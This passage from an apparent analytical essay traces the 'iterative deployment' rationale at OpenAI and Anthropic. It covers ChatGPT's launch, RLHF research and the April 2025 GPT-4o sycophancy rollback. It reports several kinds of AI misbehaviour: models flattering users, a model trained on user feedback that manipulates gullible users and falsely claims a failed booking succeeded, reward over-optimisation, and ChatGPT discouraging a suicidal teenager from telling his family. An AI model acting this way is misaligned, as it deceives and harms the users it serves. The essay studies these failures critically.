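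There is also evidence that the product wasn't ready. The assistants in Anthropic's papers invented facts, and one insisted that five is greater than seven. Attackers could still get harmful replies from every kind of model, including those trained with RLHF. But OpenAI had been selling access to InstructGPT for more than a year with comparable faults, so such faults alone did not keep a company from releasing a model. And if Anthropic held Claude back because it hadn't finished testing its safety, that is also restraint. Claude may instead have been too unreliable or expensive to sell, or a company of 50 people may have been unable to run a service for the public, but Anthropic has published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

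The story certainly benefits Anthropic. According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and that reputation helped distinguish it from larger competitors. Clark told him that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". Some critics replied that by building frontier models at all, Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure it warns about. The claim that Claude existed in 2022 would have been awkward to invent, since dozens of employees would have known whether it was true, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's motive for holding it back largely on trust.

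It is also doubtful that holding Claude back could have achieved much. Amodei said in 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" at the time. If so, Anthropic's competitors already knew roughly what was possible, and by waiting, it could delay a race only until one of them released something. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic's lead was temporary.

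Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is weak evidence about learning from release, because the company never said it was waiting for a particular result. It published no test that Claude had to pass, and in 2023 it justified deploying the model by what other systems could do, not by its own research findings.

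## November 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT's launch and the doctrine in full

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it as part of its "iterative deployment", a phrase it had used for DALL·E two months earlier. Over the next six months, the company developed the phrase into a general argument about how to bring powerful AI into the world. The launch announcement gives OpenAI's stated aims from before it knew ChatGPT would succeed. Most of what outsiders know about why OpenAI launched it that month comes from later interviews, anonymous sources and testimony in a lawsuit.

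### What OpenAI said on the day

OpenAI (2022) wrote that it was introducing ChatGPT "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". The chatbot was free during this "research preview", and the announcement did not mention revenue or competitors. Altman called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release" in posts that day (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI wrote under the heading "Iterative deployment" that lessons from releasing GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes code, had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted the passage on launch day, so OpenAI wrote it before ChatGPT became famous.

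OpenAI gave those releases a little too much credit. Its one example was the large reduction in harmful and untruthful answers that it had achieved with RLHF. Researchers had developed that method on games, simulated robots and summaries before any customer used it. Customers' requests did help OpenAI train InstructGPT, so the claim has some basis, but OpenAI named no particular lesson from Codex.

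The announcement also compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be here, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI's researchers had already reported in their InstructGPT paper that the model accepted false premises.

OpenAI had also identified several of ChatGPT's faults, and traced them to its training method, before releasing it to the public. It said ChatGPT was wordy partly because the people who trained it preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. ChatGPT also sometimes gave plausible but false answers, which OpenAI said were hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate examples written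 by people may teach it to state things it has no basis for, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the writer relies on what the writer knows.

OpenAI hoped the public would report problems it didn't yet know about, particularly harmful answers that came up when nobody was trying to provoke them. This was a sensible request, since contractors paid to attack a model can't supply such examples. Users could report bad answers and mistakes by the content filter through a form in the chat window. A contest offered up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback.

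This plan for learning was much more definite than OpenAI's 2020 hope of seeing what challenges arise in real use. But OpenAI did not say what findings would lead it to restrict or withdraw ChatGPT. Users can also report only the errors they notice, so a feedback form would miss the subtle ones that had worried Anthropic's researchers.

### Two weeks in November

Executives who spoke on the record described a project that had nearly failed. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team began building the chatbot in early 2022 because conversation would supply the constant feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Early testers didn't take to it because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot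 to the public was almost a last resort and that he had doubted it would work. Forbes, as quoted by Willison, reported that Altman and his colleagues had decided to shelve the chatbot that autumn.

According to Techyes (2024), staff also considered narrowing the product to a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued against this.

The fullest early explanation of why OpenAI changed its mind in mid-November is a *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose from 3 February 2023, which Tony (2023) reproduced in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had spent the year working towards GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then an executive gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Some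 leaders worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also reasoned that feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one.

In June 2026, Reuters cited four people who said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had led Altman to order a competing product as fast as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had been considering a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which summarises an article in *The Atlantic*, also says Altman wanted both to beat competitors and to observe real-world use.

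*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, based on interviews with four OpenAI researchers, describes the preview as partly an attempt to fix flaws by collecting public feedback. Liam Fedus, one of the four, said they hadn't wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

These accounts agree that OpenAI wanted feedback and expected little fuss, but the anonymous sources also describe competition as a central motive, which the executives don't mention. Anonymous sources may have grudges, and some of the same people may have talked to both Roose and Reuters. But Roose's column appeared only nine weeks after the launch, and his sources volunteered the feedback reason along with the less flattering one, which makes them more believable on both. OpenAI published the learning reason on the day of the launch, and insiders who were telling a less flattering story confirmed it, so the company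 did not invent it later.

Feedback was a reason to release a chatbot, even before GPT-4, but it doesn't seem to explain the timing. OpenAI could have had that feedback months earlier, and it was reportedly content to wait until 2023. The only new development reported from mid-November is the worry about rivals. If the reports are right, competition decided the date, and without it ChatGPT would probably have come out a few months later with a better model.

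OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reported that answers ChatGPT's users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to produce factual content. OpenAI did not say how much of the gain came from user feedback and how much from GPT-4 being a stronger model to begin with.

Feedback from ChatGPT users could shape the later adjustments to GPT-4 but not its base model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and wrote that it had spent more than six months making the model safer after training it. The main training had therefore finished by about mid-September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's public release.

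Amodei later said that Anthropic held Claude back to avoid starting a race. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI started racing anyway because of a rumour, without having seen Claude.

### Money, and a much larger experiment than planned

OpenAI was raising money when it launched ChatGPT, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the two. The company said the timing was a coincidence. Documents that Kahn saw projected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million, so OpenAI needed investors. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of up to $10 billion.

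ChatGPT lost money at first. Altman said each conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing, and OpenAI didn't begin selling a $20 monthly subscription until February. Quick income was therefore an unlikely motive for the launch, though a company can lose money on a free product to impress investors or get ahead of a competitor.

A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI's talk of safety often seemed to be a cover for business interests. The employee cited DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had restricted for fear of misuse and then quickly opened up when rival image generators from Midjourney and Stability AI appeared. OpenAI answered that careful testing had given it confidence in its safety systems, and its posts from 2022 do show that it was studying violations as it admitted more users. But the complaint fits the accounts of ChatGPT's launch, in which OpenAI had a real interest in learning but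 a competitor also affected how long it was willing to wait.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quoted. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Roose put the number at more than 30 million after two months, by which time New York City's schools had banned it. When Brockman tweeted in December that two million people had signed up, Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

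The size of a release matters for the learning rationale because it affects both the benefits and the risks. A preview with tens of thousands of users would probably have revealed most of the common faults. With tens of millions, OpenAI could also find rare faults, but it could no longer keep their consequences small while it studied them. It had at first let people into DALL·E 2 by the thousand, and it might have done the same with ChatGPT.

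### What the board and safety staff knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board legally controlled the company, but according to Helen Toner, its directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Toner was a director until November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned within days. In May 2024 she told a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it, and she gave the launch as an example (Fortune, 2024).

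She repeated this under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as saying she was used to the board not being informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened without any communication with it, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her testimony on this point matches Toner's.

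Two members of the board that replaced Toner's, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had already responded to the charge in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reported their view that ChatGPT was a research project and that GPT-3.5 had been available for eight months before the launch. This is a fair point about capabilities, since customers could already use a similar model. But OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT for conversation and was offering it free to anyone, and it ran the preview to find out how people would respond to that.

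Altman also testified in May 2026. He disagreed with former colleagues who called him deceptive, and blamed his firing on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

According to the passage Willison quoted, many staff in safety roles who weren't directly involved also didn't realise that ChatGPT had launched. OpenAI's announcement thanks Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, and Sandhini Agarwal, one of its policy researchers, so some safety staff were involved. That makes the passage less damaging than it first seems, since a company that releases a model to learn about safety would normally tell the people who work on safety.

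OpenAI most likely didn't tell its board about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 because everyone thought the launch was minor. That reason is innocent, but it fits poorly with the later doctrine, which treats each release as a considered step in introducing society to AI.

### From user feedback to a theory of transition

Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was giving a bigger reason for releasing its models, one that was absent from the launch announcement. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, told Kahn in January 2023 that the company wanted to "minimize the shock impact on society" of very powerful technology. She argued that disruption would be worse if people had no early experience of the technology.

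Murati also said that nobody could build AGI by staying in the lab, because developers discover how people use and misuse their technology only by releasing products. OpenAI hadn't known that people would want GPT-3 to write software until it saw them using it that way. The rest of her argument, including the example of spam, repeated the lessons of March 2022.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued for deployment mainly as a way to make the transition to AGI gradual. It expected powerful AI to speed up progress worldwide, and thought people would cope better if they could adjust in stages. Society and AI could then "co-evolve" while the stakes were fairly low. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without trying things out. It also thought that wider access would lead to more and better research and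 spread power more evenly.

The claims in the 2023 posts have different histories:

| Claim | Before ChatGPT | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Real use reveals misuse that a lab would miss | OpenAI's main lesson from GPT-3, published in March 2022 | Repeated in February and April, with more emphasis on the limits of testing |
| Society needs time to adapt | A reason in 2019 for holding back the full GPT-2 | A reason for releasing models early |
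| The arrival of AGI will be gradual | A forecast in August 2022 | Something that deployment should help bring about |
| Safety may require less openness | An expectation in the 2018 Charter | A promise to change course if the risks outweigh the benefits |
| Sales pay for research | The first reason OpenAI gave for the API in 2020 | Not offered as a reason for deployment |

The most striking change is in the argument about society. With GPT-2, OpenAI tried to give people time by withholding the strongest version. In 2023 it argued that people get time by using a weaker system before a stronger one exists. Both can be reasonable, because GPT-2's larger versions were already finished, while the 2023 argument was about AI still to come. But a lab can't decide whether to release a model solely on the grounds that society needs time. The decision depends on whether people learn more from using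 the model than they lose through the competition its release causes.

*Our approach to AI safety*, from April, was more practical. OpenAI conceded that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict every good use or abuse of its technology. It had written something similar 13 months earlier. Its newer arguments were that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its development, and that people join the discussion more effectively once they have tried AI for themselves.

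OpenAI also said in April that it released systems cautiously "to a steadily broadening group of people". That had been true of GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, but it didn't describe ChatGPT well, because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public on the first day.

On 16 May 2023 Altman made the February argument in plainer language to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said that a big part of OpenAI's strategy was to get people to use its systems while they were still weak and deeply imperfect, so that the systems would have "contact with reality" and the company could work out how to make them safer. His main new proposal was a government agency to license the most capable models, which would have taken part of the release decision away from developers. He also told the committee that he held no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer challenged this statement at the 2026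 trial because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest through another company.

### How long to wait between releases

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critical post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a company that believed the February argument would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February.

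The standard is too strict, since nobody could say when a society has fully adapted to anything, but the objection is partly right. Developers can learn about a model's faults within weeks, as OpenAI did from the flagged answers, while new laws, teaching methods and working habits take years. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which was enough time to use the feedback but far too little for schools to decide what to do about homework. That pace suited the doctrine's aim of improving models much better than its aim of helping society adapt.

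OpenAI could answer that waiting achieves little when other companies won't wait. It made a related point in April, when it called for effective global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". This is a serious defence. Even so, if rivals determine the gap between releases, the doctrine can guide how a lab uses its lessons without ensuring that the lab waits to learn them.

In February OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for example if releases were accelerating an unsafe race, and that it would then "significantly change our plans". One reader took this to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop continuous deployment if things went badly. The reader's comment appeared alongside *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a critique by someone to whom Altman had shown a draft. That reading is generous, because OpenAI set no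 threshold and named nobody outside the company who could decide that the balance had shifted. Google had by then reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and was speeding up its own AI products, but OpenAI evidently didn't consider this the kind of race it had described.

OpenAI proposed some outside checks. It wrote that independent auditors should examine systems before release, and that the most advanced labs might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. These proposals were more specific than the promise about changing plans, but OpenAI gave no dates for them.

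Other critics objected to the experiment itself. Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, complained that Microsoft, OpenAI and others were running a massive experiment with the public as test subjects. Kahn reported that some critics compared the approach to handing out loaded guns to see whether people would shoot one another. That comparison exaggerates what ChatGPT could do in 2022. The complaint about consent is harder to dismiss, because a teacher whose pupils hand in machine-written essays is part of the experiment without having signed up for ChatGPT.

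### Anthropic's argument from access

Anthropic set out its position in *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Both companies distrusted theory and wanted to learn by trying things. But Anthropic wanted to work directly with the most capable models, known as frontier models, whether or not the public used them.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that future models might turn out to be very dangerous. If they did, Anthropic thought it would be essential to produce compelling evidence of the danger, and expected that only people working with large models could do so. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn the world. In its 2023 posts, OpenAI also acknowledged extreme risks, but it didn't include proving that AI development should stop among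 its research goals.

Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. This is a problem for any doctrine of learning from releases, because years of safe deployment might look the same whether alignment is easy or impossible. Anthropic's answer was to look inside models with interpretability research and to deliberately train dangerous traits into small models in order to study them, both of which a lab can do without releasing anything.

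The two companies also disagreed about what outsiders could contribute. OpenAI expected broad access to produce more and better research. Anthropic said API access isn't enough for some of the most important safety work, such as interpretability, because researchers need to train the model and examine its internals. On this view, a safety lab has to build frontier models itself.

That conclusion is convenient for a company that builds frontier models, and Anthropic admitted that it creates "a difficult trade-off". Safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But if cautious labs worked only with models far behind the frontier, the research they considered vital would slow dramatically. Anthropic didn't say how it would know if it had got this balance wrong.

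The essay doesn't dwell on how much money a lab would need to follow this argument. Anthropic expected the computing power used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. A lab that has to stay at the frontier therefore needs enormous sums of money, and customers are an obvious source of some of it. Roose reported in February 2023 that Anthropic was in talks to raise $300 million. So a lab that follows the argument can come under more pressure every year to sell its models, even though the argument doesn't rely on public release.

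Anthropic would have little reason to build new models if researchers could learn what they need from smaller or older ones. Similarly, if OpenAI could learn as much from a limited trial as from a general release, learning would no longer justify the general release, though OpenAI could still appeal to society's need to adapt.

### Claude's release and the conditions that followed

Anthropic announced Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic had already tested the model with a few companies, including Notion and Quora, and now invited other businesses to request access. In July, it let people in the US and Britain sign up for Claude on its own website.

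Anthropic justified the release by saying that the best public systems were no longer so far behind Claude. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI considered showing people something new to be part of the benefit of a release, because it lets them prepare, while Anthropic treated novelty as a harm to keep small. Anthropic's rule is easier to follow than OpenAI's, but it lets competitors determine the timing, since every advance by another lab makes it acceptable for Anthropic to release something stronger.

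In March Anthropic had also promised to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published them in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic borrowed from the rules for biological laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. It placed its existing models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that showed early signs of being able to act autonomously, or that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook.

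Anthropic would not release a level 3 model if expert testers could get it to give meaningful help with a catastrophe. It also had to protect such a model against theft, which is a risk even before release. It promised to pause training if its models' abilities grew faster than it could put the safeguards in place. To find out in time, it would test models for dangerous abilities at least once for every fourfold increase in effective computing power.

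In February, OpenAI had promised to change its plans without specifying what would trigger a change. Anthropic's policy specified triggers and a consequence for each, so outsiders could at least ask whether the company had kept its word. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and could amend the policy.

Learning from users played little part in these rules. A model had to pass its tests before release, and the tests could only check for dangers that somebody had already thought of. OpenAI expected public use to reveal the others. Anthropic put off defining level 4 so that experience with weaker models could shape the rules for stronger ones, but it committed to defining that level before it first trained a level 3 model.

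## 2022 to 2025: what releases taught about feedback-trained models

In the best-documented failures of RLHF-trained chatbots, somebody had usually seen the danger coming years before it showed up widely in public use.

| Failure | Early warning | Research evidence | Trouble in public use | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2021 | 2022 and 2023 | Measurable by 2023, conspicuous in April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update and promised new tests |
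| Over-optimised reward models | 2016 | 2020, with closer measurements in 2022 | Wordy answers from ChatGPT in November 2022 | Retraining on fresh comparisons, a method older than ChatGPT |
| Harm to vulnerable users | 2020 | 2024 | 2020, then on a much larger scale in 2025 | OpenAI added safeguards and tests from August 2025 |

### Sycophancy in the laboratory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) credits Ajeya Cotra with warning in 2021 that models trained on people's judgements might learn to give answers that only look good. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in RLHF models by asking them multiple-choice questions. In each question, the user first introduced himself as someone with certain views, for example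 on politics, and the models tended to pick answers that matched those views.

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether the same thing happened in real products with more natural requests, using two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

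To find out why, the team took 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's contractors had made for its 2022 assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The team then fitted a simple model of the contractors' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the fitted weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, so contractors did not simply reward flattery.

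The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the answer that agreed with the user, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the correction lower 45% of the time. These rates are close to the worst case, because the team had picked each answer that agreed with the user as the best of 4,096 attempts.

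RLHF was not the only cause of sycophancy. Some forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down the source by comparing 13 versions of openly published models, from base model to release. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with further training did so. The comparison required the intermediate versions, not conversations with the public.

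*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) reported the experiment most relevant to what OpenAI did next. The researchers took a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, repeatedly collecting new ratings and retraining. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use if the user wanted encouragement. In a booking task it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through.

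Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users gullible. The model learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and filtering the training data sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The set-up was artificial because the model could see in each user's background whether they were gullible. But Williams and colleagues pointed out that a company could collect the same kind of data by repeatedly releasing a model and retraining it on users' reactions. Such a release programme could therefore teach a model to exploit its users.

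### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and by April 2025 OpenAI had updated it several times to adjust its personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

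Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former staff. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said the new version felt slightly off.

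OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Without such a test, the company had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it decided to rely on the metrics.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the weakness was in how OpenAI made decisions as well as in what it measured.

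OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

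On Tuesday 29 April, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The longer explanation followed on Friday 2 May, with several promises:

- OpenAI would treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as a reason to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks.
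- In some cases it would first offer a model to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back only to a version from late March, one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

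### What the update taught OpenAI

Researchers already knew that people reward agreement, that reward models learn this preference, and that thumbs-up ratings can make the problem worse. A sycophancy test before launch would probably have caught it. OpenAI mainly learned from the release that its checks had missed a known fault.

Some of what OpenAI learned was new. It could not have foreseen the changes' combined effect from the literature, because no single change seemed harmful. It also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A lab can't learn this from contractors, because it concerns how the public uses the product.

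But the A/B test was itself a release, and its result was misleading. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model, and they did. Adding users to the trial would only have made that result more precise. The full release worked better as a test because people could complain in their own words, but a few thousand volunteers could have done that too. OpenAI's promise of a volunteer phase suggests that it drew a similar conclusion. The case is a much stronger argument for testing with real users than for sending an update to hundreds of millions of them within two days.

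### Reward models pushed too far

GPT-4o's trouble began with the ratings, which favoured agreement. Even when the ratings are sound, a reward model can fail if developers train a model too hard against it, as OpenAI's summarisation team showed in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect precisely.

People's judgements are too expensive for such measurements, so the team let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for them and treated its scores as the truth. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those judgements, optimised a language model against each one, and watched what happened to the true score. It rose and then fell, following simple formulas:

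choosing the best of n answers: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the drift D in Anthropic's experiments, α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's errors reduce the gain. In the first formula, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the gain is gone when d reaches 5. Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. The team worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

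Gao and colleagues also found that the drift penalty did no more in their experiments than stopping the training early would have done, though they warned that other settings might give a different result. Fresh feedback looked more promising. They calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the training into k rounds and training a new reward model for each would produce an extra gain of β × d × ln k, but they did not test this. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain would be about 1.4 points. The fresh comparisons can come from contractors, as Anthropic's had earlier that year.

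Very little of this knowledge came from public release. Gao and colleagues mentioned that optimised models in OpenAI's other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. ChatGPT had the same fault when it launched the following month. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiments as its closest empirical precedent, and notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

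They acknowledged that their set-up leaves out the possibility that ratings don't match what people really want. That mismatch is what went wrong with GPT-4o, which would have learned to flatter users even if it had been trained with a perfect model of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Public use of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, led the company to a badly set reward that nobody had been looking for. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff who looked into its verbal habits found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Months later they traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage playfulness had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to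 responses outside that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, so it had the same habit. The stakes were trivial, but this is a good example of a developer learning a training method's faults from release.

### Vulnerable users and long conversations

Harm to vulnerable users is arguably the clearest example of something labs learned from the public, and the early warnings also came from use. In 2020 Replika was using OpenAI's API for a companion app, and some users said they depended on their chatbots to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.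 In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, became threatening in long conversations and told a journalist that it loved him.

OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024. Working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 recruits who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Unlike most ChatGPT users, the recruits had agreed to take part in a study. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who are already lonely may use a chatbot more, so this result doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

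In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders began to receive strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, took his own life in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

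His parents sued OpenAI in August. That month, OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. On 2 September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that OpenAI had begun to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which applied the safety rules more consistently, and planned further changes for the next 120 days.

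OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed heavily attached to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been unwell anyway, and OpenAI cautioned that conversations this rare are hard to count.

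OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, 92% of the updated model's answers complied, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the update than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI said its models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations based on real situations. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that giving a model safety summaries of earlier conversations had improved its responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%.

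OpenAI could not have learned from contractors how many people in crisis would turn to a chatbot, or which long conversations went wrong. It changed both its model and its tests in response to what it learned from public use, as a lab practicing iterative deployment is supposed to do. But it had known since 2020 that people in crisis used its technology, and its testers could have held long conversations themselves. It began to look for this kind of harm more than two years after it released ChatGPT to the public.

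### Threat reports and Clio

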